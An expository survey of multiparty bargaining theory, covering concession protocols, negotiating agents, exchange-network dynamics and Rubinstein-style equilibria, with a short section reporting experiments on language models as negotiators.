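The standard formal version of such talks is the monotonic concession protocol. In each round, the parties make offers simultaneously, each either repeating its last offer or making a concession. They reach agreement when one party's offer is at least as good for each of the others as its own offer. If nobody concedes in a round, the talks fail and everyone gets the disagreement payoff.

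With two parties, a concession is any new offer that the opponent prefers to the previous one. Either party can always make one by adopting the other's offer. For larger groups, Endriss lists seven ways to define a concession. The table gives his results for each, except for one entry on Pareto concessions, which the example after the table proves.

| Concession | The new offer must | Can someone always make one? | Must the talks end? | Can the others check it? |
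|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | be better for every other party | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pareto | be better for at least one other party and worse for none | No | Yes | If they report their gains |
| Weak | be better for at least one other party | Yes | No | If they report their gains |
| Utilitarian | raise the sum of the others' utilities | Yes | Yes | No |
| Egalitarian | raise the lowest utility among the others | No | Yes | No |
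| Nash | raise the product of the others' utilities | Only if every agreement gives everybody a gain | Yes | No |
| Egocentric | be worse for the party that makes it | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the seven has all three properties. Weak concessions are always possible, because any party can adopt the offer of someone who is still dissatisfied, but they may never end. If three parties want budgets of 0, 30 and 90, the middle one could alternate between offering 30 and 45 forever, because each change pleases one of the other two. The other six criteria prevent such cycles because each concession moves a party's offer up a fixed ranking. Endriss also assumes a finite number of possible agreements, so the concessions must eventually end.

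A utilitarian concession is also always possible. If there is no deal yet, some party prefers its own offer to the current offer with the highest total utility. If that party switches to the highest-total offer, its new offer has at least as high a total as its old one but gives the party itself less, so the others together must get more.

Nobody can verify that an offer meets this criterion. In two-party talks, each side can tell from its own preferences whether the other has conceded. But checking whether the sum of the others' utilities has risen requires knowing all of those utilities on a common scale, and a party may have reasons to misreport its own. A strong concession can be checked without this knowledge, because any party that does not gain from the new offer can see that the rule has been broken.

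### A deadlock among three towns

Three towns, A, B and C, must agree on a site for a shared hospital. If they don't agree, no hospital is built, an outcome worth 0 to each town. A currently proposes the northern site, B the eastern and C the southern.

| | North (A's offer) | East (B's offer) | South (C's offer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to A | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Value to B | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Value to C | 3 | 1 | 2 |

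No offer satisfies everyone, because B prefers its own proposal to North, C prefers its own to East, and A prefers its own to South. If A gives up North for either of the other sites, C is worse off. If B gives up East, A is worse off, and if C gives up South, B is worse off. So no town can make a Pareto concession, or a strong one, since every strong concession is also a Pareto concession. The talks fail under either rule, although all three towns would rather have the hospital at any of these sites than not at all.

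The towns can reach this position from ordinary openings. Suppose each first demands the hospital for its own centre, a site worth 10 to that town and nothing to the others. Moving from there to the sites in the table is a strong concession by every town. The three central sites then cannot resolve the deadlock, because each is worth nothing to two of the towns. The rule does not prevent this deadlock, but good strategy might, since a more calculating A would have moved to East, which it prefers to North.

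Endriss's paper used a different example for Pareto concessions. In *Errata*, a later correction, Endriss withdrew it because one party could in fact make such a concession, and called the question open. The hospital example resolves that question. Endriss adds in the correction that the old example still works for strong concessions, but the move described there raises one opponent's utility from 2 to 4 and the other's from 2 to 3, so it is also a strong concession. The hospital example shows that the result for strong concessions is still right.

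A utilitarian rule would break this deadlock. If B switches from East to North, A's payoff under B's offer falls from 3 to 2 and C's rises from 1 to 3, so their sum goes up. A and B then both propose North, which C prefers to its own offer, so the three have a deal. But this requires B to make an offer that A likes less than B's previous one, and a mediator's revision of a common draft is often worse for one party too.

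### Zeuthen's rule with a third party

Even when a concession is possible, the parties need to know whose turn it is to concede. Zeuthen's ratio compares a party's offer with the other side's offer, but with three parties there are two other offers. One natural extension uses whichever current offer is worst for the party. Endriss shows how this goes wrong. Suppose A's offer is worth 10 to A and 9 to each of the others. B's offer is worth 10 to B, 8 to A and 5 to C, and C's offer is worth 10 to C, 8 to A and 5 to B. A has the lowest ratio, 0.2 against 0.5 for the others, so A must concede, even though A's offer is easily the best compromise. If the only alternatives are the other two offers, A will have the lowest ratio again after adopting either one.

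The other extension is based on the products of gains, and the party whose offer has the lowest product concedes. In the example above, this rule correctly does not require A to concede. But it no longer guarantees that the talks end at the largest product. In a case Endriss gives, A's offer is worth 5, 3 and 3 to the three parties, a product of 45, while the other two offers each have a product of 80. B and C would get only 2 from their own offers, so A's offer is acceptable to both and the talks end there. Endriss acknowledges that the case is somewhat unrealistic, because B and C do not open with their favourite offers.

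With two parties, the risk ratio and the Nash product always select the same person to concede. With three, they can select different people, so Harsanyi's argument about tolerance for risk no longer supports the claim that successive concessions move towards the Nash solution.

### Counting offers

Negotiating software often has to work without knowing the other side's utilities. One program, MiCRO, ranks all possible agreements from best to worst for its own side and works down the list. It proposes the next agreement only if it has made no more distinct offers than its opponent. Otherwise it repeats an earlier offer. Each new offer is an egocentric concession. The opponent cannot verify this, but it can count the distinct offers it has received.

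*MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (Aguilera-Luzon, de Jonge and Larrosa, 2025) addresses whose concessions an agent should match when it has two opponents. If agents keep pace with the faster opponent, two of them will go on conceding to each other while a third concedes nothing and may end up with a deal that suits only itself. Keeping pace with the average has a similar weakness, so the paper has each agent keep pace with the slowest opponent.

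This version could deadlock. Suppose B has made one fewer offer than A and C. A waits for B and repeats an old offer. B is ready to make a new offer, but it prefers A's offer to the next agreement on its own list, so it accepts. C rejects A's offer and repeats an old one of its own, because it is also waiting for B. Nobody's count has changed, and the same thing can happen in every later round. The fix was to count accepting a new offer as a concession, just like proposing one. The problem never arises with two parties, because one acceptance ends the talks.

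Aguilera-Luzon and colleagues tested the revised agent in ten scenarios against the 2015, 2017 and 2018 winners of an annual competition for negotiating software. It had the highest average utility, 0.814 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its lead over the 2018 winner, which scored 0.805, may be due to chance. It also reached agreement less often, in 92.6% of its negotiations compared with 98.3%. When all three parties used MiCRO, they averaged 0.837, and none could have gained by switching to one of the other programs. Matching the slowest party thus protects an agent from exploitation but makes it miss some deals.

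### Several issues and unknown preferences

Parties who knew one another's preferences would not need to concede step by step. In *Multi-player Multi-issue Negotiation with Complete Information*, Wu, de Weerdt and colleagues analyse a game in which any number of parties divide several resources before a deadline and lose something by waiting. Each party can work backwards from the deadline to find what the others will accept, so if an agreement is possible, they reach it in the first round. Gradual concession makes more sense as a way to search for acceptable terms when nobody knows what they are.

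Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues, in *Multiagent Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Incomplete Information*, propose a method for this search, called sequential projection. The parties negotiate over packages, so each offer sets a value for every issue and is a point in a space with one dimension per issue. All of them open with their own favourite package and then take turns. A party whose turn it is accepts the current offer if it is good enough. Otherwise it does the following:

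1. It lowers the utility it demands, though never below its reservation value. This enlarges the region of packages that it would accept now.
2. It averages everyone's latest offers, including its own.
3. It proposes the package in its region that lies nearest to this average.

Suppose three parties are negotiating over a budget and a completion date, and each prefers packages closer to its ideal. Their ideals form an equilateral triangle with sides of length 2, with A at (0, 0), B at (2, 0) and C at (1, 1.73). Each party opens by proposing its ideal, so the average proposal is (1, 0.58). A then lowers its demand to accept any package within 0.4 of its ideal, and proposes (0.35, 0.20), the acceptable package closest to the average. This moves the average to (1.12, 0.64). B makes a concession of the same size and proposes (1.68, 0.24).

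Each party uses only its own preferences and the others' offers, so it doesn't have to know what the others want. The step also avoids the question of whether an offer helps every opponent. A party concedes by lowering its own demand (an egocentric concession), then uses the freedom this gives it to move towards the group.

Zheng and colleagues prove that, under three conditions, the offers converge to terms acceptable to everyone. Utilities must be strictly concave, which implies that a mixture of two acceptable packages is also acceptable. The zone of agreement must have an interior, so it cannot be a single point or a line. And the parties must be willing to concede all the way to their reservation values, though they may do so at different speeds.

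The proof rests on a property of convex regions. Let w be the average of the latest offers, x the nearest point to it that the party will accept, and z any package that all the parties now accept. Then

distance(x, z)² ≤ distance(w, z)² − distance(x, w)²

So whenever a party must depart from the average, its new offer is closer to z than the average was. The offers cannot keep getting closer to z by a fixed amount, so the departures must shrink to zero, and the offers close in on one another. The zone's interior matters because such a z has to exist after a finite number of concessions. If the zone is a single point and the parties approach their reservation values without reaching them, they might never all accept that point at the same time.

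In the example, the centre of the triangle is about 1.155 from each ideal. If every party will eventually accept packages up to 1.2 from its ideal, their regions overlap around the centre and the method succeeds. If they reach those limits in finite time, the offers come within any chosen distance of each other in finite time.

The theorem guarantees acceptable terms, but they may be inefficient. In simulations with random preferences and two to nine parties, the product of utilities averaged between 88% and 93% of its value under the Nash solution. Two parties needed about 72 rounds on average, and nine needed about 97.

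### The reward for holding out

Since the theorem allows any speed of concession, a party has reason to concede slowly and let the others make the larger concessions. Zheng and colleagues address this with a reactive rule. Each party calculates how much it gained from the change between each opponent's last two offers, then lowers its own demand by the smallest of these gains. They claim to prove that a rational party would then have no reason to deviate.

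One argument for continuing to concede is that if one party stops, the others will notice within a few rounds and stop too. The talks may then stall even though a zone of agreement exists. The party that stopped cannot rule this out because it does not know the others' preferences, and it would prefer an agreement to a breakdown, so it should keep conceding.

This shows that holding out is risky, but not that it is a mistake. Suppose a breakdown is worth 0 to a party, full cooperation would bring it 0.5, and stopping now would bring it 0.7 if the others still reach its terms. Stopping is the better choice whenever the chance of a stall is below (0.7 − 0.5)/0.7, or about 29%. This threshold is Zeuthen's ratio again, and the argument establishes only that the chance of a stall is above zero. It also doesn't cover a party that slows down without stopping. Carrying out the threat also hurts the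 parties who do so, because they lose the agreement too, and each of them might do better to start conceding again.

The reactive rule can go wrong even among honest parties. If one opponent's latest change makes no difference to a party, the smallest amount is zero and the party does not concede. In the simulations the rule also ignores the direction of the change, so an offer that has become worse for a party counts as a concession just as much as one that has become better by the same amount.

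In one simulation, five parties were negotiating over three issues when one stopped conceding. The others soon stopped as well, and they reached no agreement even though their zone of agreement was not empty. The remaining simulations required every party to keep conceding, so the favourable averages describe groups in which everyone cooperates. The later journal version, *Automated Multilateral Negotiation on Multiple Issues with Private Information* (Zheng, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2016), still proves convergence but relies on computational experiments for robustness against deviation.

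### Compatible in pairs but not together

Sequential projection cannot find a zone of agreement if none exists, and when there are several parties, talks between pairs can make it falsely seem that one does.

On a single issue, if each party accepts an unbroken range and every pair of ranges overlaps, then some value is acceptable to everyone. Suppose three parties would accept budgets of 20 to 60, 40 to 90 and 50 to 100. Every pair of ranges overlaps, and all three parties would accept any budget from 50 to 60. The same holds for any number of parties. The highest lower limit and the lowest upper limit belong either to the same party or to two parties whose ranges overlap, so the first cannot exceed the second. Every party accepts any value from the first to the second.

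With two issues this reasoning fails. In the earlier example, the three ideals lie at the corners of a triangle. If no party will accept a package more than 1.1 from its own ideal, the acceptable regions are three discs of radius 1.1. Any two discs overlap, because the midpoint of each side is 1 from both its ends. But the point that comes closest to suiting all three parties is the centre, which is 1.155 from every corner and so lies just outside every disc. Any two parties could therefore agree on a package, but the third would reject it.

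During the talks, this failure would look much like success. As the parties conceded, their offers would move towards the centre, and at full concession they would settle about 0.095 apart, on a scale where the ideals are 2 apart. None of the parties could tell from the offers whether the last gap would ever close. Helly's theorem, a standard result about convex sets, gives the check they would need, but only if their regions are convex. With two issues, a group of any size has a common zone if every three of its members do. With k issues, the parties must check every set of k + 1 members.

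Some preferences are not convex, meaning that a party accepts two outcomes but rejects some of those between them. A council might accept a budget of 10 or less, which abandons a bridge, or of 80 or more, which completes it, but reject anything in between because the bridge would be left unfinished. Suppose a second party accepts 0 to 50 and a third accepts 40 to 90. The council and the second party can agree on up to 10, the council and the third on 80 to 90, and the second and third on 40 to 50, but no budget suits all three. So even on a single issue, if one party rejects the middle, agreement between every pair does not guarantee that all the parties can agree.

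Such a party can also defeat the method when a deal does exist. Suppose the council negotiates with just one other party, which accepts anything from 0 to 60. Both would accept any budget up to 10. But if the council offers 80 and the other party offers 60, the average is 70, and neither can accept a budget closer to 70 than its current offer. They will therefore repeat these offers forever. To reach a deal, the council would have to jump from 80 to 10, which is further from the average.

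### Concessions by language models

The convergence theorem assumes that parties keep conceding and refuse terms below their reservation values. In recent experiments, language models acting as negotiators often did neither.

In *Diversity Without Fidelity* (Andric, 2026), five agents negotiated over a regulation for up to fifteen turns, after which an authority decided any open issues. On each turn an agent chose to support, oppose, concede, counter or leave, and gave a short reason. In 314 of 315 runs without structured notes, the agents reached no agreement. GPT-5.2 with reasoning made a counterproposal on every turn. DeepSeek V3.2 with reasoning looked far more flexible. In a scenario about electricity cuts, its agents softened their positions in 93% of runs, but all fifteen runs ended without a deal. In each, at least one agent was still rejecting a core demand in the final turns.

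Agreement was possible under these rules, since the models agreed in 141 of 180 runs when they kept their own running notes on open issues and on concessions made and received. A ready-made summary did not help. Andric also ran simple scripted negotiators. A group that conceded more as the deadline approached agreed in 14 of 15 runs, while a group that conceded only after someone else had done so never agreed, because nobody made the first concession. MiCRO avoids this because an agent that is level with its slowest opponent makes the next new offer.

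In this experiment, a concession was any action the agent labelled as one. The scenarios assigned no payoffs, so the results cannot show whether these moves would have met any of Endriss's criteria. The parties also faced no penalty if the authority decided, which may have made holding out more attractive than it would be elsewhere, although the scripted conceders agreed under the same conditions.

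A high rate of agreement can also be misleading, because agents may accept deals they should refuse. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, gave each of five agents private scores for packages covering five issues and a minimum score below which it should refuse. A deal needed four of the five votes. In the baseline runs, GPT-5.4-Mini without reasoning reached a deal in 99.5% of games, but in 67.8% of those deals at least one agent accepted a package below its own minimum. With reasoning, it reached a deal in 95.5% of games, and the share of deals with such an acceptance fell to 14.7%. Gemini 2.5 Flash never accepted a package below its minimum, but it reached a deal in only 47% of games.

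In a third experiment, the failure came from the choice of offer. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining* (Ali, 2026), copies of the model Qwen3-Next-80B represented three groups. One representative asked for a plan, another made the only offer, and all three had to approve it. In one game, the groups would get 41, 42 and 42 without a deal. The second representative asked for a plan worth 51, 58 and 60. The proposer instead offered one worth 77, 33 and 71, which was better than the requested plan for the third group but much worse for the second. The second representative voted no, so the groups got the no-deal amounts.

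In all 60 games of the final experiment, the representative who stood to lose asked for a plan that would benefit everyone. When the proposer saw the payoffs and a reminder that it needed three votes, such a plan passed in only six games. When it also saw how many groups would gain from each plan, the number rose to 31. The voters approved every offer that helped all three groups, so such a plan failed to pass only when the proposer didn't offer it. The proposer saw the payoffs in both versions and could have counted the gainers itself. Even with the counts, it did about as well as if it had picked at random, since two of the four plans helped everyone.

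## Equal splits between pairs in a network

Many parties can bargain at once by making deals in pairs, as workers and employers or buyers and sellers of houses do, rather than seeking one agreement that suits everyone. Each pair can split its gain equally, but the gain depends on what both sides could get from somebody else, and those alternatives change as other pairs bargain.

Economists call a network of possible trades an assignment market, and sociologists call it an exchange network. A link joins any two players who could trade, and its value is the sum they would share if they did. In the basic model, each player can trade with only one other.

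In a line of four players, A and B could share 8, B and C could share 6, and C and D could share 2. The most valuable pairing is A with B and C with D, which produces 10. If each pair divided its sum equally, A and B would get 4 each, and C and D would get 1 each. But B and C would then have 5 between them and could share 6 together, so both would have a reason to leave their partners.

### Stable and balanced outcomes

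An outcome is stable if no two players could both gain by leaving their current arrangements and trading with each other. So the payoffs of any two linked players who are not partners must add up to at least the value of their link. In the line, B and C must together get at least 6. Many divisions meet this condition, including (4, 4, 2, 0) and (0, 8, 2, 0), where payoffs are listed from A to D.

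A balanced outcome is a stable outcome in which each pair splits equally whatever is left after both partners receive the value of their best alternatives. A player's best alternative is the most it could get from somebody else while leaving that person's payoff unchanged, or zero if there is nothing to get. Each pair therefore reaches the Nash bargaining solution, with the best alternatives as the disagreement point. Unlike the fixed disagreement point in Nash's problem, this one depends on every other bargain in the network.

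The line has one balanced outcome, in which A gets 1.5, B gets 6.5, and C and D get 1 each. B and C could share 6, and C already has 1, so B could get 5 by trading with C. A has nobody else to trade with, so A and B set aside 5 of their 8 for B and split the remaining 3 equally, which gives A 1.5 and B 6.5. C could get nothing from B, who already has more than 6, so C and D split their 2 equally. The outcome is stable because B and C together have 7.5, which is more than the 6 they could share by trading with each other.

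B never trades with C, but the option to do so raises B's payoff from 4 to 6.5. Deal-me-out, the rule that the outside-option experiment supported, would give B only the 5 it could get from C. The resulting division, (3, 5, 1, 1), is also stable, so the argument for 6.5 depends on the balance condition.

### Seven rounds of offers

Bayati, Borgs and colleagues (2014), in *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks*, describe how players might find a balanced outcome without knowing the whole network. In each round, every player tells each neighbour the best offer it could get elsewhere. If i and j could share v, and their alternatives are aᵢ and aⱼ, then i offers j

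aⱼ + ½(v − aᵢ − aⱼ)

Party i offers j the value of j's alternative plus half the surplus. If the two alternatives add up to more than v, i offers only v − aᵢ, or nothing if aᵢ is larger than v. Nobody commits to a partner while the offers are still changing.

Suppose the players in the line start by assuming that they have no alternatives.

| Round | B offers A | A offers B | C offers B | B offers C | D offers C | C offers D |
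|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 5.5 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 6.25 | 4 | 0.5 | 1.75 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 2 | 6 | 4.25 | 0 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.875 | 6.125 | 4.75 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 1.625 | 6.375 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 7 | 1.5 | 6.5 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

C seems to be in a strong position after the first round, because B has offered it 3 and D therefore offers everything it has, which is 2. This position depends on B's interest, and A is meanwhile making B better offers. By round 4, B offers C nothing, and C goes back to an equal split with D. C's low payoff means that B could partner with C on good terms, which strengthens B against A. From round 2 on, A and B make each other their best offers, as do C and D, so the right partners are clear well before the terms settle.

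### Renegotiating from a stable outcome

The earliest of these processes, in Rochford's *Symmetrically pairwise-bargained allocations in an assignment market* (1984), relies on much stronger assumptions. The market has two sides, such as workers and jobs, the best partners are already matched, and the payoffs are stable. The pairs then renegotiate one after another, each splitting its surplus equally given the other pairs' latest terms. Rochford proved that balanced outcomes always exist in such a market, and that the process reaches one if it starts from the stable outcome that is best for everyone on one side.

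The line is a two-sided market, with A and C on one side and B and D on the other. The stable outcome that A and C like best is (4, 4, 2, 0). When A and B renegotiate, B could get 4 from C, so they split the other 4 equally, which raises B's share to 6. C can then get nothing from B, so C and D agree to take 1 each. B could now get 5 from C, so A and B renegotiate again and agree on 1.5 for A and 6.5 for B. Nothing changes after that.

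Where the process starts can affect where it ends. Roth and Sotomayor (1988), in *Interior Points in the Core of Two-Sided Matching Markets*, showed that starting from one side's favorite stable outcome leads to that side's favorite balanced outcome. Suppose two sellers and two buyers form a ring in which any seller and buyer could share 1. If both sellers get s and both buyers get 1 − s, every player could get the same payoff from the other possible partner, so neither pair has surplus to split. The outcome is therefore balanced for every s from 0 to 1, even if one side gets everything. Roth and Sotomayor concluded that the search for a "fair" outcome in such markets may be intractable.

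*The cooperative game theory foundations of network bargaining games* (2010) also objects that a network can have too many balanced outcomes for them to predict much, and proposes the nucleolus instead. The nucleolus is the single division that makes the worst-treated group as well off as possible relative to what it could earn alone, then does the same for the next worst-treated group, and so on. In the ring, it gives everyone one half because the two sides are in identical positions.

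Rochford's process resembles an older one that Richard Stearns introduced in *Convergent transfer schemes for N-person games* (1968) for cooperative games in general, where groups of any size can create value. It compares how much each of two players would gain or lose by joining the best group without the other, after paying that group's other members what they now get. The player with the weaker claim then transfers some payoff to the other. According to *Dynamics of Cooperative Games*, such transfers can converge to points of the kernel, a set of divisions in which these claims are in balance. Balanced outcomes are the stable outcomes that also lie in the kernel. At (4, 4, 2, 0), B could leave A and lose nothing, while A would lose 4 without B. Transferring half the difference from A to B leaves them with 2 and 6, as in Rochford's first step.

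### When a balanced outcome exists

Some networks don't divide into two sides. For example, any firm might be able to merge with any other. Jon Kleinberg and Éva Tardos proved in 2008 that a network has a balanced outcome exactly when it has a stable one, and gave an efficient method for calculating a balanced outcome.

Suppose players could work part-time with several partners, as long as their hours added up to no more than one full job. A stable outcome exists exactly when such arrangements cannot produce more in total than the best set of exclusive pairs. They never can in a two-sided market, so Rochford did not need this condition. In other networks, whether they can depends on the values of the links. For example, if three players are all linked, with one link worth 2 and the others worth 1, the pair with the valuable link can take 1 each. This outcome is stable because the third player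 cannot offer either of them more than 1.

Kleinberg and Tardos's method requires someone who knows every value in the network. They left open whether players who know only their own neighbourhood could reach the same outcome by bargaining.

### Convergence with fixed partners

In *Convergence of Local Dynamics to Balanced Outcomes in Exchange Networks*, Azar, Birnbaum and colleagues (2009) studied a process in which partners are fixed in advance but can start from any division. One pair at a time divides its value so that both partners gain equally over their best alternatives, or as close to equally as possible without giving anyone a negative payoff. The pairs can go in any order, as long as every pair keeps getting turns. Azar and colleagues proved that the payoffs always converge, and that the limit is balanced if any balanced outcome exists with those partners.

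To see why that last condition matters, suppose B were paired with C in the line, and A and D were alone. B could get 8 from A, and C could get 2 from D, so their alternatives total 10, which is 4 more than the 6 they have to share. If they split the shortfall equally, each gets 2 less than their alternative, so B gets 6 and C gets 0. The process stops there, even though A and B have only 6 between them and could share 8.

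Even with the right partners, the payoffs may never exactly reach their balanced values. If every link in the line were worth 1, B and C would each get 2/3 in the balanced outcome. Starting from equal splits, B's share would rise to 0.75, then C's would rise to 0.625, then B's would fall to 0.6875, and so on. The shares approach 2/3 but never equal it, because each is a fraction whose denominator is a power of 2.

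Azar and colleagues proved only that the time needed to come close grows at most exponentially with the size of the network. Draief and Vojnović (2012), in *Bargaining Dynamics in Exchange Networks*, found much faster convergence for lines and rings with equal values, where the time grows with the square of the number of pairs. In a line of 100 pairs that all update at once, the remaining error takes about 2,000 rounds to shrink to roughly a third of its size, and a line of 200 pairs needs about four times as many rounds.

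Fixing the partners first also leaves out much of the bargaining, because B's threat to leave A for C is hard to believe if everyone already knows B will trade with A.

### Convergence while partners are still open

In the model of Bayati and colleagues, players find partners and settle terms at the same time, as they did in the seven rounds above. In the general version, players move their reported alternatives only part of the way towards the latest offers. With this damping, the offers converge in every network from any starting point. If a stable outcome exists, the resulting payoffs are balanced. If the best pairing is also unique, even when part-time arrangements count, each player's best offer comes from its partner in that pairing. If two pairings tie for best, some player has two equally good offers, and the offers alone cannot determine which one it should choose.

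The proof uses the fact that errors cannot grow. An offer with a positive surplus equals (v − aᵢ + aⱼ)/2, so if neither alternative changes by more than 0.1, the offer cannot change by more than 0.1. Damping then makes the remaining differences shrink to zero.

The speed of convergence does not depend on the size of the network. If the largest value is 1 and players move their reports halfway each round, after t rounds every reported alternative is within about 1.13/√t of the best offer available elsewhere. The difference falls below 0.05 after about 510 rounds.

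Finding the right partners can take much longer. The bound on this time grows with n⁴/g², where n is the number of players and g is the margin by which the best pairing beats the next best arrangement. Doubling the number of players multiplies the bound by 16, and halving the margin multiplies it by 4. The earlier paper *A Natural Dynamics for Bargaining on Exchange Networks* (Kanoria, Bayati and colleagues, 2009) also guaranteed convergence in polynomial time, but only when the balanced outcome was unique and a similar margin was positive.

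### Three players and one deal

In a triangle where any two players can share 1, no outcome is stable. Each pair would need at least 1 between them, so the three payoffs would have to add up to at least 1.5. But only one pair can trade, so the payoffs add up to at most 1.

Suppose A and B agree on 0.5 each. C has nothing and approaches A. A already has 0.5, so they split the other 0.5, which gives A 0.75 and C 0.25. B is now left out and approaches C, who has less to lose than A. C keeps 0.25 and they split the other 0.75, so C gets 0.625 and B gets 0.375. A then approaches B, and they agree on 0.6875 for B and 0.3125 for A.

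If the outsider always approaches the poorer of the two partners, the terms converge to 2/3 for the player who leaves a partner and 1/3 for the outsider. Yet the partnerships never last, because the abandoned player can always make a better offer to whoever has 1/3.

In the model of Bayati and colleagues, by contrast, the offers settle at once, with every player offering 0.5 to both of the others. These offers are no more useful, because all three players expect to earn 0.5 when there is not enough money for that, and nobody has a reason to prefer one partner to the other. The theorem that offers always settle therefore does not guarantee a deal.

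### Swapping terms in a ring

Simultaneous moves can prevent convergence even when many balanced outcomes exist. In the ring of two sellers and two buyers, suppose one seller has agreed to 0.8 and the other to 0.4. If both pairs always split their surplus at the same time, the sellers swap terms in every round, forever.

Moving only halfway towards the new terms, known as damping, solves this because both sellers then go straight to 0.6. Taking turns also works, but the price then depends on the order. Both sellers end up with 0.4 if the seller with 0.8 renegotiates first, and with 0.8 if the other does. Draief and Vojnović prove that without damping, this kind of oscillation can occur in any ring with an even number of pairs. With damping, everyone converges to the average of the initial terms, so who benefits depends on the opening positions.

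### Unequal bargaining power

A patient player may get more than half of the surplus. A longer version of *Bargaining dynamics in exchange networks* (Bayati, Borgs and colleagues, 2010) covers the case where each pair divides its surplus in a fixed proportion other than one half. The offers still settle, and suitable outcomes exist under the same condition as before. But the right partners may take exponentially long to emerge, even in a two-sided market where sellers have only slightly more power than buyers.

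The proof uses a ring of players in which some pairs split the surplus unequally. From certain starting offers, every offer is almost consistent with the others, so the offers barely change, even though some player's offer from the wrong partner beats the right partner's by at least 1. If the unequal splits are one third to two thirds, the construction implies a wait of at least 256 rounds with 80 players and at least 262,144 rounds with 160. Small changes in each round are therefore not evidence that the players are close to the right partners.

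A different procedure avoids the delay by first finding the best pairing and then adjusting the terms within the set of stable outcomes. Bayati and colleagues point out that this procedure describes bargaining poorly, for the same reason that the earlier models with fixed partners do.

### What the players do not consider

In all these models, the players follow a rule without considering whether another strategy would pay better. For example, they report their alternatives truthfully, although B would gain by exaggerating. If B convinced A that C would pay 7 instead of 5, A's share would fall from 1.5 to 0.5. The models do not specify how A could check B's claim.

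They also do not explain when players stop negotiating and sign. A would prefer to sign in round 1, when B offers 4, but B does better by waiting. If B and C instead agreed on 3 each in that round, A and D would have nobody left to trade with, and the four players together would earn 6 instead of 10. Players cannot tell from their own offers whether the right partners have emerged, because this depends on the size of the network and the margin between pairings, which they do not know.

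Dilip Abreu and Mihai Manea studied players who do think ahead, in a model where pairs leave the network once they agree. In some networks, if strategies depend only on the current situation, every equilibrium wastes part of the possible gains, even when players are very patient. With more complicated strategies, every network has an equilibrium that approaches full efficiency as players become more patient. However, they assume that players know the whole network and its full history, which may be less realistic than assuming that players follow a simple rule.

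### Exchange networks in the laboratory

Sociologists have tested these predictions by having subjects bargain in a small network. Bayati and colleagues describe the usual design, in which each link carries a sum of money and each subject can make one deal per round. Subjects often know only who their neighbours are and what those links are worth. They play several rounds on the same network to give their bargaining time to settle, and the experimenters compare what people earn in different positions.

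Even simple networks give distinct predictions. If three subjects form a line with links worth $1, the middle subject should get the whole dollar, because the person left out would always accept a little less. With four subjects in a line, the two in the middle should each get about 67 cents. Deal-me-out would give them only 50 cents, because their alternative is worth no more than that.

Azar and colleagues write that balanced outcomes match the experimental data "quite well", but they give no figures for the size of the errors. Kanoria and colleagues more cautiously say that some of the predictions agree with the experiments but that rival theories also exist. Skvoretz and Willer, for instance, compared four theories of power in a 1993 experiment. They corrected for the effects of particular pairs of subjects, since results can depend on who is bargaining as well as on their positions in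 the network. A later experiment found that more patient subjects earned more, which a model with equal splits cannot explain.

The evidence is therefore better for the general claim that good alternatives raise a player's earnings than for the exact predicted shares. It also comes from small networks, where a subject can learn in a few rounds who is likely to be left out. Such experiments cannot show whether people in a market with thousands of participants would find balanced terms, or how long they would bargain before settling for less.

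## Compromise proposals put to a vote

When one agreement has to cover everyone, the parties need a rule for how many of them must accept it. A middle proposal that survives under one rule can fail under another. Suppose three parties want budgets of 0, 30 and 90, and a budget of 45, halfway between the extremes, is already in force. If every change needs unanimous consent, the budget stays at 45, because the party at 0 would block any increase and the party at 90 would block any cut. If two votes out of three are enough, the parties at 0 and 30 replace 45 with 30.

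### Two parties, each with a veto

When only two parties bargain, both must accept a proposal, and a threat to hold out could support almost any division if the other side believed it. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, ruled out empty threats by requiring each party's plan to be its best choice at every point in the talks, including after an unexpected offer. For example, a party that expects 50 in the next round, and values that at 45 today, should accept 46 now even if it has said it would refuse.

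In the alternating-offers game, where δ again measures the parties' patience, this requirement leaves only one outcome. Ray (2006), in *Binding Agreements I*, gives a short proof. Let M be the largest share of the surplus that the party making an offer could get in any equilibrium of this kind, and m the smallest. A party that refuses becomes the next proposer, so refusing is worth between δm and δM. This gives two limits on what the current proposer gets:

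m ≥ 1 − δM and M ≤ 1 − δm

Substituting one into the other shows that m is at least 1/(1 + δ) and M is at most 1/(1 + δ), so both equal 1/(1 + δ). In the sale of the machine, raising δ from 0.9 to 0.99 cuts the first proposer's share of the 80 from about 42 to 40.2. The proposer's only advantage is the other side's loss from waiting another round, which is small when the parties are patient.

The result depends on the cost of delay being proportional to the gain. If each round instead costs the first proposer 1 and the other party 2, the first proposer gets all 80. The surplus must also be finely divisible. Binmore and colleagues point out that if two people must split a dollar in whole cents and δ is above 0.99, any division can be an equilibrium, because waiting a round costs less than the smallest possible concession.

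### Three parties, each with a veto

With three parties instead of two, bargaining no longer has a single equilibrium outcome. In an example by Avner Shaked, three parties take turns proposing a division, and all three must agree to it. If the discount factor δ is at least 1/2 and below 1, every division is an equilibrium outcome, even one that gives a single party everything.

Suppose A, B and C are dividing 90, with a discount factor δ of 0.9, and all expect A to get 70 and B and C to get 10 each. B proposes 30 each. Because B has asked for more than the expected 10, everyone now expects C to get the whole 90 in the next round. C refuses the 30, since 90 a round later is worth 81 today, and B ends up with nothing. B does better to propose the expected split of 70, 10 and 10.

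The threshold is 1/2 because some party must gain by refusing a proposal that departs from the expected division. A proposer who departs from it keeps something, so the other two get less than 90 between them and at least one gets less than 45. That party gains by refusing if 90 in the next round is worth at least 45 now. The same threat enforces the punishment. If A or B then tried to keep part of C's 90, expectations would shift again, in favour of a party that the new proposal left with less than half.

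With only two parties, the proposer could offer the other side nearly everything, and for any δ below 1 the other side would do worse by waiting. With n parties, if the first to refuse makes the next proposal, Ray puts the threshold for δ at 1/(n − 1). Among ten parties, any division can therefore hold even if each round of delay destroys 85% of the surplus.

### Restoring a single prediction

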